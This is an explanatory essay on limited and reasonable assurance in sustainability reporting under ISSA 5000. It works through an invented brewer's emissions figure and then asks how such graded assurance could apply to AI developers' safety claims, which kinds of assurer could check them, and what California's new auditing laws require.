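# Limited and reasonable assurance in sustainability reporting, and what graded assurance of AI safety claims would need

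## What an assurance report is and what the two levels mean

Many companies publish a sustainability report each year alongside their financial accounts. It covers topics such as greenhouse gas emissions, water use, injuries at work and conditions at suppliers. The company gathers the data and writes the report itself, and its readers (investors, lenders, employees, regulators) have few ways to check it. In an assurance engagement, an independent firm (the assurer) examines all or part of the report, gathers evidence and publishes a written conclusion on whether the information is free from serious error.

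The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards for this work, recognises two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is the level of a financial audit. Limited assurance takes less work and leaves a greater risk that an error goes unnoticed. ISSA 5000, the board's new standard for sustainability information, covers both.

### The parties, the criteria and the evidence

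In this invented example, a brewing group reports that its fourteen sites emitted 48,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent last year. This unit converts other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide according to how strongly they warm the climate. The group has publicly promised to stay below 50,000 tonnes.

The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) lists five elements that an assurance engagement must have: a relationship between three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report.

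The three parties are the brewer, the assurer and the readers, whom the standards call "intended users". The brewer is responsible for the figure and usually hires the assurer. It can be one of the assurance report's readers but not the only one, under the framework published with the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard for assurance outside financial accounts. A consultant who reviews the brewer's emissions data only for its managers is therefore not providing assurance.

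The subject matter is the gas that left the fourteen sites. The brewer applied criteria to produce information about that gas, the figure of 48,000 tonnes, and the assurer's conclusion is about the figure. The assurer can therefore give a clean conclusion whether or not 48,000 tonnes is too much for a brewer of this size.

Criteria are the benchmarks for measuring or evaluating the subject matter. For the brewer they would include a rule on which sites count and a method for converting fuel burned into tonnes emitted. A company can take its criteria from a published reporting framework, write its own, or combine the two. Different criteria can give different totals for the same company, so readers need access to the criteria to make sense of the figure. The evidence might consist of meter readings, fuel invoices and the spreadsheets in which head office adds up the sites' emissions.

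### Material misstatement and engagement risk

The *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (ISSA 5000), as reproduced by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025), defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company discloses and what it would have disclosed had it applied the criteria properly. Misstatements can result from error or fraud, and they include omitted or obscured information.

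A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence decisions readers make using the information. Suppose the brewer forgot a site that emitted 6,000 tonnes. The true total would then be 54,000 tonnes, and investors would want to know that the company had broken its promise. An arithmetic error of 50 tonnes would probably not affect anyone's decision. The assurer must judge materiality by the needs of readers as a group, and does not ordinarily consider the special needs of individual readers.

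Engagement risk is the risk that the assurer gives a clean conclusion on information that contains a material misstatement. It does not include the risk of wrongly finding fault with a sound figure, or the assurer's own business risks, such as a lawsuit or bad publicity.

The IAASB divides engagement risk into three components:

- Inherent risk is the chance that the figure goes wrong in the first place, before anyone at the company checks it. Staff at some of the breweries may read the meters by hand.
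- Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent the error or to catch it in time. Head office may not notice that only thirteen sites sent in their data.
- Detection risk is the chance that the assurer's procedures miss it too.

The assurer directly influences only detection risk. If the meters are unreliable and head office checks very little, the assurer can reduce engagement risk only by doing more or better work.

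According to the IAASB, materiality is the same at both levels when the readers and purpose are the same, because it depends on what the readers need to know. An assurer working at the limited level therefore cannot accept larger errors. The missing 6,000 tonnes are material at either level, but an assurer is more likely to find them when working at the reasonable level.

### Who does the measuring

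The brewer measured its own emissions and the assurer checked the result, which is an attestation engagement under the standards. In a direct engagement, the assurer measures the emissions itself. It might send its own engineers to the fourteen sites, calculate the tonnage and publish the total in or with its assurance report. The calculation is then no longer done by the company, which has an interest in a flattering number. However, the assurer's own measurement could be wrong, a further risk that the IAASB lists separately as measurement or evaluation risk.

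ISSA 5000 covers only attestation engagements. The board also wrote the requirements of ISAE 3000 (Revised) for attestation engagements, but assurers may adapt and supplement them for direct engagements.

### The two definitions

Paragraph 18 of ISSA 5000 contains the definitions of both levels, and both turn on engagement risk.

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the assurer reduces engagement risk to a level that is acceptably low in the circumstances, then gives an opinion on whether the company measured and presented the information in line with the criteria. Some risk remains, because reducing it to zero is very rarely possible or worth the cost. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition gives the reasons. Assurers test samples, and internal controls have limits. Most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and assurers must use judgement to gather and weigh it. Sometimes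 the subject matter itself, such as a forecast, is uncertain.

In a limited assurance engagement, the assurer reduces engagement risk to a level that is acceptable in the circumstances but higher than for reasonable assurance. The assurer does less work than reasonable assurance requires, but must still aim for a level of assurance that is "meaningful" in their professional judgement. The assurer also words the conclusion differently, stating whether, based on the procedures and the evidence, anything has come to their attention that suggests a material misstatement.

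For the brewer, a clean conclusion would read roughly as follows at each level.

| Level | Clean conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Limited | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company did not prepare its figure of 48,000 tonnes, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria. |
| Reasonable | In our opinion, the company prepared its figure of 48,000 tonnes, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria. |

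Practitioners often call the limited form a "negative" conclusion and the reasonable form a "positive" one. These labels can mislead, since both conclusions are good news for the brewer. The reasonable form is a statement about the figure itself, while the limited form is about what the assurer noticed after a certain amount of work. The value of a limited conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much work the assurer did.

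### A range with no percentage attached

By definition, limited assurance must be meaningful, which requires that it be likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Under the standard's guidance, limited assurance covers everything from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, likewise says that limited assurance can provide a range of levels of comfort.

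Paragraph 9 of ISSA 5000 describes the assurance obtained in a limited engagement as "substantially lower" than in a reasonable one. This is hard to reconcile with a range that extends to just below reasonable assurance. Paragraph 9 probably describes the ordinary case and the range describes the outer limits, but a reader who sees only the word "limited" cannot tell whether the engagement was ordinary or near one of those limits.

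ISSA 5000 does not define either level as a percentage of confidence, such as 60 per cent for limited assurance and 95 per cent for reasonable assurance. According to its guidance, the level of assurance that an assurer plans to obtain in a limited engagement cannot ordinarily be quantified. The IAASB treats the assessment of engagement risk, at either level, as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. Its implementation guide states that there is no minimum amount of further work for a limited engagement as such, but the assurer must still have sufficient appropriate evidence for the conclusion.

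The assurer therefore has to decide where in the range an engagement should fall, and the factors the standard gives for this decision can conflict. The worse the consequences of a wrong conclusion for readers, the more assurance they need for the conclusion to be meaningful. Sometimes the consequences are so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. But the assurer may also consider that readers expect a limited conclusion quickly and at low cost. Accepted practice for similar engagements is another factor.

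In the brewer's case, one firm might question the head-office staff, compare this year's total with last year's and look into anything odd. Another might visit several sites and recalculate part of the total. If both find nothing wrong, and each judges that it has done enough work to give meaningful assurance, they can sign the same limited conclusion. I doubt most readers would guess from the conclusion alone how different the two engagements were.

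 The standard requires the report to describe the work for that reason among others.

### How the levels match a financial audit and a review

Both levels come from financial reporting. The IAASB staff's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) equates reasonable assurance on sustainability information with the level an auditor obtains in an audit of financial statements. It equates limited assurance with a review of financial statements, which is a lighter examination than an audit. The word "audit" ordinarily refers to financial statements and other historical financial information, so an assurer who does equivalent work on the brewer's emissions signs an "assurance report".

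An equal level of assurance does not make the underlying data equally good. A brewer may have kept double-entry accounts for a century but counted its emissions for only three years. The staff also point out that some investors may expect the same confidence in sustainability information as in the audited accounts they are used to. In January 2025, most jurisdictions that were making assurance mandatory were nonetheless starting with limited assurance and planning to move to reasonable assurance later.

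### The standards and their dates

ISAE 3410, on greenhouse gas statements, is the oldest of the three relevant standards. The IAASB approved it in March 2012 for assurance reports covering periods ending on or after 30 September 2013. ISAE 3000 (Revised) followed in December 2013 and applies to assurance reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. It covers all assurance engagements except audits and reviews of historical financial information. An assurer checking the brewer's greenhouse gas statement under these standards would apply the general requirements of ISAE 3000 and the specific ones that ISAE 3410 adds.

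The IAASB approved ISSA 5000 in September 2024 and published it after the Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB's work, certified it that November (IAASB, 2025). The standard applies to information about reporting periods that start on or after 15 December 2026, and to information as at a specific date on or after that day. Assurers may use it earlier. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the standard first applies to the 2027 report. Because ISSA 5000 is a standalone standard, assurers need not also apply ISAE 3000 (Revised).

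ISAE 3410 lapses on the same effective date, as the IAASB (2025) announced in May 2025. ISAE 3000 (Revised) remains in force for other subjects but no longer applies internationally to sustainability information. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions Sustainability Assurance* (2025), written by the board's staff, sets out exceptions for countries that move more slowly. Assurers can keep using ISAE 3000 (Revised) if their country has adopted it but has not yet adopted ISSA 5000, and they can keep using a local version of ISAE 3410 if national law requires it. They cannot claim in either case that their sustainability work complies with the IAASB's standards.

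National versions can also differ in content. India's accountancy institute has issued its own standard, SSA 5000, which applies from 1 April 2027. It leaves out the international standard's provisions on joint audits and forward-looking statements, according to Business Standard's *ICAI issues new standard on sustainability assurance, effective April 2027*.

### Where AI developers make safety claims

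Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make their safety claims mainly in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for, which thresholds matter and which safeguards it intends to apply once a model reaches them. A system card reports how the developer tested a particular model, what the tests found and which safeguards are in place. A risk report gives the developer's assessment of the danger its models pose and its reasons for thinking that danger acceptable. A test result in a system card is the nearest equivalent to the brewer's 48,000 tonnes. A safety framework mixes promises about future conduct with thresholds that could serve as company-written criteria, and the conclusion of a risk report is largely a judgement, often about events that have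 not happened. ISSA 5000 covers only sustainability matters, so an assurer engaged to check such claims would ordinarily use ISAE 3000 (Revised). Checking the developer's own test results would be an attestation engagement. If an outside body ran its own tests against agreed criteria and gave a conclusion on the results, that would be closer to a direct engagement.

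## Checking that a claim can be assured at all

Before an assurer agrees to check the brewing group's figure of 48,000 tonnes, it has to find out whether the work could support a conclusion. Paragraphs 75 to 84 of ISSA 5000 set out the preconditions for this. At this stage the assurer has only preliminary knowledge: what the company intends to report, how much of that the engagement would cover, and what management has said.

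If a precondition is missing and the company cannot fix it, the assurer must decline the engagement. An assurer that the law requires to accept, such as a public-sector auditor, goes ahead anyway, but its report must not refer to ISSA 5000.

### Who is responsible, and for what

Under paragraph 76, the assurer considers whether the company has a process for deciding what to report. It also evaluates whether management has a reasonable basis for the information. For the brewer, this would mean that someone at head office is responsible for the emissions figure and staff follow a routine for collecting and checking data from the fourteen sites. The IAASB accepts in its implementation guide that such routines may be less developed than those behind the financial accounts, but management must still have a reasonable basis for the information.

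Paragraph 77 requires the subject matter to be identifiable and open to consistent measurement or evaluation. A company's greenhouse gas emissions generally qualify, according to the guide, because accepted definitions and methods exist. The company's effect on global temperature might not, because it is hard to separate from the effects of deforestation and other causes. An imprecise measurement does not disqualify a subject if the assurer can still gather enough evidence about the result.

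### The five marks of suitable criteria

Under paragraph 78, the assurer checks that criteria exist for everything the engagement would cover, and identifies where they came from. It may presume that criteria are suitable if they are part of a law, or if a recognised standard-setter developed them through a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. This presumption doesn't apply to criteria from a journal article, a commercial product or the company's own staff. If a company wrote its own criteria, the assurer may ask why it needed them, how it developed them and whether it considered what readers need. According to the guide, a company may write biased criteria without intending to.

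Suitable criteria have five characteristics, and each example below fails one of them. The retailer, the manufacturer and the employee survey are adapted from the guide, and the brewer's cases are invented.

- Relevance: the resulting information helps readers make decisions. A retailer measures its reputation through a customer survey, but its criteria do not require it to disclose how many customers it asked or how it chose them. Investors may not be able to use the result.
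- Completeness: the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably affect readers' decisions. A manufacturer has sound criteria for the share of green energy in its own plants. The next year it adds its "major suppliers" to the figure without defining which suppliers are major.
- Reliability: different assurers would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The brewer counts "serious" spills but does not define the word, so one assurer finds three and another finds eleven.
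- Neutrality: the criteria cover the unfavourable as well as the favourable. A company's criteria for reporting an employee survey allow it to publish only the questions that produced good answers.
- Understandability: readers can identify the main points and judge whether they matter. The brewer combines water, energy and waste into one score out of 100 and scatters the weights over three documents. Few readers could tell what a rise from 61 to 68 means.

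Criteria can be reliable without giving exact answers. In another of the guide's examples, a company estimates its market share from its own sales and its competitors' accounts. This method can count as reliable if it gives a fair indication of the share and the company discloses its data and assumptions.

If only some of the criteria fail, the assurer can cover the disclosures whose criteria pass. It can ask the company to develop better criteria for the other disclosures, leave them out, or clearly label them as outside the engagement. In an attestation engagement, ethics rules bar the assurer from taking over management's responsibility for selecting or developing criteria, although the assurer may help write down criteria the company has already developed.

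Paragraph 78 also requires the assurer to evaluate how readers will get the criteria, for example whether the criteria will be in writing, in enough detail and with the version identified. A company that uses its own criteria can include them in its sustainability report.

### Evidence and a rational purpose

Under paragraph 79, the assurer considers whether it can expect to obtain the evidence it needs. It may be unable to if the company hired it too late or threw away old records, or if a supplier outside the company's control holds the data. Under the guidance reproduced by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, the need for access is the same for limited and reasonable assurance. Even in a limited assurance engagement, the assurer may have to investigate further if something suggests a material misstatement.

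A company with little reporting experience may do better to start with a readiness assessment, a separate engagement in which a firm looks for missing preconditions and gives no assurance. The firm's advice can threaten its independence if it later assures the same report.

Paragraph 80 requires the engagement to have a rational purpose. The engagement as a whole must be useful to readers and not mislead them, and its scope must be appropriate. For limited assurance, the assurer must also expect to obtain meaningful assurance. Paragraph 84 covers reports whose wording is fixed by law. If readers may misunderstand that wording and no added explanation would help, the assurer must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it.

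### Assurance on the flattering figures only

Suppose the brewer emitted less than the 50,000 tonnes it had promised, but missed its water target and had twice as many injuries. It asks for assurance on the emissions figure alone. Even if the assurance report is completely accurate, a reader could still think that an outsider had checked the whole sustainability report.

Under the guidance in ISSA 5000, a scope may not be appropriate if, for example, it includes good news but leaves out missed targets, or if it omits significant sites or information likely to matter to readers' decisions.

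The assurer has to find out why the company chose that scope, and there may be a good reason. The brewer, for example, may have started collecting injury data only this year and not yet have a reasonable basis for the figure. The IAASB guide describes a water utility that has received many complaints about its drinking water and is under investigation over its wastewater. The utility asks for assurance on only those two subjects. This narrow scope may be acceptable, since readers are likely to care most about these figures.

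The assurer can also look at the information management uses for its own decisions. If the brewer's board reviews injury rates every month, readers probably want them too, and the claim that the data are not ready is harder to believe. If the assurer concludes that the scope would mislead and the brewer will not widen it, the engagement lacks a rational purpose and the assurer must turn it down.

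### Problems that surface after the work has begun

Sometimes the assurer discovers that the criteria are unsuitable only after it has accepted the engagement. Under paragraph 83, it must then consider withdrawing. If it stays, it must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

Paragraph 87 deals with a company that wants to change the terms midway. Suppose the brewer has ordered reasonable assurance, and in the third month the assurer finds that four sites kept no fuel invoices. The assurer cannot get enough evidence for a clean opinion, so the brewer proposes switching to limited assurance.

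The assurer must not agree to change the engagement without a reasonable justification. Under the guidance, being unable to obtain sufficient evidence may not be a good enough reason, and the same applies to removing information from the scope (the four sites, for instance) to avoid a qualified conclusion. A change in what readers need, or a misunderstanding about the engagement's purpose, may justify a new level of assurance.

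If the brewer refuses to continue on the original terms, the assurer must withdraw where the law allows and determine whether it has a duty to tell the board, the owners or a regulator. Even when a change is justified, the assurer may not disregard the evidence it already has, so the missing invoices would still count in a limited engagement.

Without this rule, a company could begin every engagement at reasonable assurance and switch to limited assurance whenever the evidence was insufficient, and readers would see only a clean limited-assurance conclusion.

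### Four safety claims put to the same test

The preconditions in ISSA 5000 can also be used to test whether AI developers' claims can be assured, although the standard does not govern those claims. The four model claims below range from a single test score to a forecast.

| Claim | Criteria an assurer would need | Who writes them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. "The model scored 41% on this biology test under the stated conditions." | The questions, the answer key, the scoring rule and the test conditions | The test's authors; the developer usually sets the conditions |
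| B. "We followed our framework's release procedure." | The procedure, divided into steps that leave a record | The developer |
| C. "The model does not reach capability threshold T." | A definition of T and a rule for deciding from the evidence whether a model has reached it | The developer; no common decision rule exists |
| D. "The risk of catastrophe from deployment over the next year is low." | Definitions of "catastrophe" and "low", and a method for estimating the risk | No accepted set exists; the developer would have to write its own |

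For claim A, many published tests already supply most of the criteria, and an assurer could rerun the test or inspect the records of the original run. But a test from a journal article is not presumed to be suitable, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, lists weaknesses in the tests that outside evaluators now use. Some are of poor quality. Others may have leaked into the training data, which would mean the model had already seen the questions. It is also often unclear whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, so a score of 41% could be accurate and still fail on relevance.

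The test conditions need as much care as the questions. They include the model version, the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools available and whether the safeguards were on. Switching on a tool or relaxing a filter can change what a system does, so a score from one configuration may not hold for another. Making the questions available to readers can also be difficult, because a developer may have good reason to keep questions about dangerous biology secret. The developer would then have to publish enough about the subjects, format and scoring for readers to understand the result.

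A developer could also choose a selective scope, as the brewer did. It could run ten tests and ask for assurance on the most reassuring one. It could also offer its best-behaved model for checking while riskier internal models go unexamined, a mistake that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "portfolio blindness".

For claim B, the criteria are the developer's own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published such a framework by May 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance. Such a review does not examine whether the framework is adequate to the risks, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak release procedure could earn a clean conclusion on claim B.

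How precise the criteria are depends on how they are drafted. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to review a framework. A reviewer can apply it as written, translate it into controls and check each one, or translate it into processes and rate how mature they are. If a framework requires "appropriate testing before release", an assurer would struggle to say what counts as a breach. If the developer restates this as "the head of safety signs the test report before the release date", the assurer can look for the signature and the date. In an assurance engagement, the developer would have to adopt the restated version as its own.

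The developer can also rewrite its framework. If it loosens the release procedure a week before a launch, claim B may be true only under the new version. The assurer would need to identify which version the claim refers to and ask why the framework changed. Under ISSA 5000's guidance on neutrality, changes that always improve the result are a matter for the assurer to consider.

Claim C depends on how the developer defines the threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

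This definition does not specify how much help is meaningful, or whether a year of undergraduate chemistry counts as a basic background. It also leaves open whether a novice must succeed in a laboratory, or whether it would be enough for a novice to write a plan that experts find plausible. Two competent assurers could study the same test results and disagree, so the definition on its own probably fails on reliability.

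A developer could fix much of this by publishing a decision rule before testing. Under one invented rule, a model stays below T if novices using it complete at most ten percentage points more of a set laboratory task than novices using only 2021 tools. An assurer could check a result against that rule, but the conclusion would cover only whether the result meets it. Readers would still have to decide whether ten points is the right limit.

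Claim C also concerns what a model cannot do, and a model's poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that auditors need versions of the system without its safeguards in order to put an upper bound on the danger. The paper's sample conclusion for the lightest kind of audit is that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". "Reliably" and "novel" would need the same treatment as "meaningful".

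Claim D has the largest gaps. ISSA 5000's guidance suggests that criteria for forward-looking information cover the basis for the assumptions, their uncertainty and the estimation method. Developers and evaluators do not typically publish substantive threat models (accounts of who could cause harm and how), and *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves a standard method for assessing a company's overall risk to future research. Some companies also define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have released, as Homewood and colleagues note. Under that definition, a competitor's release could make a previously unacceptable risk acceptable.

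The subject matter may also fail, for much the same reason that one company's effect on global temperature does. If an attacker used several companies' models along with other tools, it would be hard to say how much of the risk came from one deployment. Whether anyone could gather enough evidence for claim D is a separate problem, which belongs with other statements about the future. A developer could make a narrower claim, for example that it prepared its risk report by its published method and disclosed its main assumptions. That claim would be much easier to check, but readers would not learn from it whether the risk is low.

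### Why a lower level does not help

Under ISSA 5000, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and the same is true of the subject matter. A developer whose claim fails on either therefore could not get limited assurance instead, even though it is a lighter check.

A misstatement is a departure from the criteria, so if nobody has defined "low", no estimate of the risk can be a misstatement. An assurer could look for a week or a year and truthfully report that nothing had come to its attention. The wording would match the limited conclusion on the brewer's emissions, but it would give readers no reason to be more confident.

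Suitable criteria are only a minimum requirement, and the level of assurance that claims A to C could receive also depends on the available evidence. Lawmakers can still require an audit before anyone has written precise criteria, as the EU did for large online platforms under its Digital Services Act.

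## Choosing who gives the assurance

Once the brewing group knows that its 48,000-tonne figure can be checked, it has to hire an assurer. It could ask the accounting firm that audits its financial statements, an engineering consultancy that knows boilers and refrigeration, or a certification body that already inspects its plants. These firms come from different professions and have traditionally worked to different standards.

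The IAASB intends ISSA 5000 to suit all assurers, and its staff call the standard "profession agnostic". Any assurer may use it if they follow the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) and belong to a firm that applies ISQM 1, a standard on how firms manage the quality of their work. Other rules can replace either the code or ISQM 1 if they are at least as demanding. Accountancy Europe (2023), which represents the accounting profession in Europe, supported this open design when the standard was a draft.

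The IAASB points out that each country decides who may provide assurance, and that some countries reserve the work for auditors. A provider that meets the two conditions may therefore still be barred from it.

### The ethics code and the quality standard

The ethics code requires assurers to be honest, objective, competent and independent of the company. A consultancy that owns shares in the brewer, or that built the brewer's emissions spreadsheet, would have trouble meeting the independence requirement.

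In January 2025, IESBA launched a part of its code for sustainability assurance, written for assurers of every profession. Its strictest independence rules apply only to engagements that matter to the public as much as a financial audit does. IAASB and IESBA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives two tests for this. The company must report under a general-purpose framework, and either the law must require the information or the company must publish it to support decisions by investors or other readers. The brewer's annual sustainability report would probably pass both. A single figure prepared for one bank probably would not, so the code's older, more general independence rules would apply. Accountants must follow those rules, while IESBA only encourages other assurers to do so.

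ISQM 1 applies to the whole firm, which must set objectives for the quality of its work, identify what could prevent it from meeting them, and put safeguards in place. For example, an engineering consultancy that realises its managers sometimes accept jobs in industries they know little about might require a second partner to approve every new client. The firm must also decide which engagements need a review by someone outside the team, monitor whether its safeguards work, and fix those that do not.

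Large accounting firms already need such a system for their financial audits. Building one could be expensive for an engineering consultancy. The consultancy's existing rules may be good enough, but under ISSA 5000 an "appropriate authority" in the country has to decide that. This could be a regulator, a national standard-setter, an oversight body or an accreditation organisation that a public authority recognises. According to the IAASB, alternative rules need not match ISQM 1 exactly, but they must cover the same matters and achieve the same aims.

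If no authority has made that decision, the consultancy must either apply ISQM 1 itself or not claim that its work complies with ISSA 5000. An assurer that uses a different ethics code must also name the code and the authority that approved it in the assurance report.

### How engineers and certification bodies work

Many specialist firms use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which calls the checking of past emissions "verification". Several ISO standards apply at once, and the International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that accredit such firms, groups them in its *MLA Member List* (2025). For the brewer, they would divide up as follows.

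| Standard | What it governs |
| --- | --- |
| ISO 14064-1 | How the brewer calculates and reports its emissions |
| ISO 14064-3 | How the verifier checks the result |
| ISO 14066 | What the verification team must know |
| ISO 14065 | How the firm that employs the team must operate |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | General rules for verification firms in any field |

ISO 14064-3 also distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance, so an engineer's statement can look much like an accountant's. The outside check differs in that an accreditation body, such as Accredia in Italy, examines whether the engineer's firm meets the relevant standards. The IAF lists staff qualifications, training and experience, properly calibrated equipment and quality assurance among the factors that matter for certification bodies.

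A firm could try to find the most lenient accreditation body. EU law makes this difficult by requiring a firm to use its own country's body, with some exceptions, such as when that body does not offer the service. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, says the rule prevents a "market for accreditation".

Another standard, AA1000AS, comes from the consulting and standards organisation AccountAbility and has two levels of assurance, "moderate" and "high". An assurer can use it to examine whether a company follows AccountAbility's principles, for example on involving the people its business affects, and can also check whether selected figures are reliable. The brewer could therefore get a report on how it consults the neighbours of its breweries, which a check of the emissions total would not cover.

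### Who may do the work in the EU

Under the CSRD, the EU's sustainability reporting directive, the firm that audits a company's financial statements usually also assures its sustainability reporting. Accountancy Europe's *CSRD transposition tracker* explains that member states can also allow a different auditor or an "independent assurance services provider" to do this. Such a provider need not be an auditor but must be accredited for this work.

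Member states have used this option differently. France lets accredited independent bodies compete with auditors, while Italy reserves the work for registered auditors with additional sustainability training. A French engineering firm may therefore be unable to offer the same service in Italy. Auditors qualify in every member state, according to a January 2025 summary by WPK, the German chamber of public accountants.

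Accountancy Europe's *CSRD transposition tracker* (2025) shows that 20 European states had adopted the directive into national law by 5 September 2025, six had introduced draft laws, and three were still drafting or consulting. *Sustainability assurance landscape after CSRD* (2026) considers scenarios for how the market for mandatory assurance could develop, including a monopoly of auditors and open competition between auditors and independent providers.

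### Accountants or specialists

Accountants argue that they know how to test a claim against evidence, that they work under detailed independence rules, and that they can be sued or lose their licence for careless work. Specialists answer that none of this helps an assurer who doesn't understand the process that produced the number.

Two examples in the IAASB guide show why both arguments have merit. In the first, a food company says its emissions fell because it cut production during a lockdown. A member of the assurance team finds this odd, since people might buy more tinned and dry food in a lockdown, and checks the sales records, which show that sales rose. The team decides to ask how the company sold more while producing less and, if necessary, to check whether it had large stocks left from the previous year. An accountant would probably do well here, because the evidence is in ordinary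 business records.

In the second example, a mining company reports on its contribution to the United Nations' development goals but leaves out the goal on life below water. An assurer who doesn't know that the company's production processes could be contaminating water sources may never ask why the goal is missing, and wouldn't know which records to request.

Accounting firms have held the larger share of the market. *The State of Play in Sustainability Assurance* (International Federation of Accountants, 2021) reviewed 1,400 companies in 22 jurisdictions. About half had obtained some assurance, and audit firms or their affiliates carried out 63 per cent of the engagements.

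Market share is weak evidence of quality, and the older research does not clearly favor either accountants or consultants. In *Assurance on Sustainability Reports*, Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua (2009) studied 2,113 companies from 31 countries that published sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004. Companies with a greater need to look credible were more likely to buy assurance, but no more likely to choose an auditor to provide it. In *Evidence of assurance enhancing the quality of voluntary environmental disclosures*, Moroney, Windsor and Aw (2012) compared large Australian companies with and without assurance. The assured companies scored higher on an index of disclosure quality, but scores did not differ significantly overall between those that had hired accountants and those that had hired consultants.

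These results are weak evidence that the two groups do equally good work. Companies choose their own assurers, so a careful company may publish a good report whoever checks it. An index of disclosure quality mainly measures how fully a company reports, so it could miss the errors that an assurer is supposed to find. In some experiments, the type of provider also changes how much readers trust a report.

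### Who could check an AI developer

At least four kinds of organisation could give assurance on AI developers' safety claims: audit firms, certification bodies, technical evaluators that test what models can do (such as the non-profit METR), and government institutes (such as the UK's AI Security Institute). The table describes each kind only roughly, and individual organisations will differ.

| Provider | Competence | Independence | Access | Liability |
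| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit firm | Strong on records and controls, usually weak on testing models | Detailed rules, but may sell the developer other services | By contract, with long experience of confidential records | Lawsuits, professional discipline, loss of licence |
| Technical evaluator | Strong on designing and running model tests | Few common rules, and may rely on developers for funding or computing | Negotiated with each developer | Mainly contract and reputation |
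| Certification body | Strong on management procedures | Accreditation rules on impartiality | Documents and interviews, rarely the model itself | Contract, and possible loss of accreditation |
| Government institute | Can combine model testing with secret knowledge of weapons | No fee from the developer, but open to political pressure | Often voluntary, unless a law requires it | Answers to government, with little recourse for readers |

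The best choice of assurer depends on the claim. If a developer says that its model scored 41% on a biology test, a technical evaluator can rerun the test. An audit firm is better placed to check that the developer followed its release procedure, because that means finding out who approved what and when. A claim that the model stays below a dangerous capability threshold needs both kinds of work, because the assurer has to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the developer disclosed all the results.

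ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to control its use or development of AI. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certifying management systems.

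This certification would be useful evidence that a developer has, for example, a working procedure for reporting incidents. It wouldn't show whether the 41% is correct or whether a particular model is dangerous. A company is also either certified or not, with no equivalent of limited and reasonable assurance.

### Putting the skills together

Assurers have long hired experts to fill gaps in their knowledge. An accounting firm checking the brewer's emissions might ask a refrigeration engineer to estimate how much gas has leaked from the cooling equipment. The firm still signs the report and remains responsible for the conclusion. ISSA 5000 also requires the engagement leader to be involved closely enough to judge whether the important decisions were sound.

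This requirement could be hard to meet in AI. Suppose an accounting firm hires a technical evaluator to decide whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. If the accountant in charge cannot understand the evaluator's answer, the firm's signature adds little to the evaluator's opinion. The evaluator could instead lead the engagement and hire accountants to check records, but it would need the quality system and independence rules that many technical organisations lack.

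A firm might also want to reuse tests that an evaluator has already run for the developer. For sustainability engagements under the strictest rules, IAASB and IESBA say that a firm may use earlier assurance work only after satisfying itself that the other assurer was independent. If the earlier work was not assurance, no specific independence requirement applies, and the firm must judge what steps to take.

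Most outside tests of AI models do not follow an assurance standard, so under similar rules they would probably fall under the second case. An evaluator with close ties to the developer could then supply much of the evidence for a report that appears independent. A scheme for AI claims would do better to require the same independence check in both cases.

### California's two laws

Two bills on AI auditing became law in California on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns organisations with expertise in AI risk, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Illinois also has an audit law.

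SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for granting it and develop procedures for revoking it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The criteria refer to a system or model "in operation", so it is unclear how they apply to one that the developer has not yet released.

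The law does not require any developer to hire such an organisation, and the legal benefit of doing so is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but does not settle it.

An earlier draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have gone much further. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

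Another version had two sets of standards, neither of which is in the final law. According to the California State Assembly, the minimum standards covered compliance with California law and the advanced standards covered systems that went well beyond it. These standards grade how safe a system is, whereas limited and reasonable assurance describe how thoroughly someone has checked. A system could be found to meet the advanced standards after only a superficial check.

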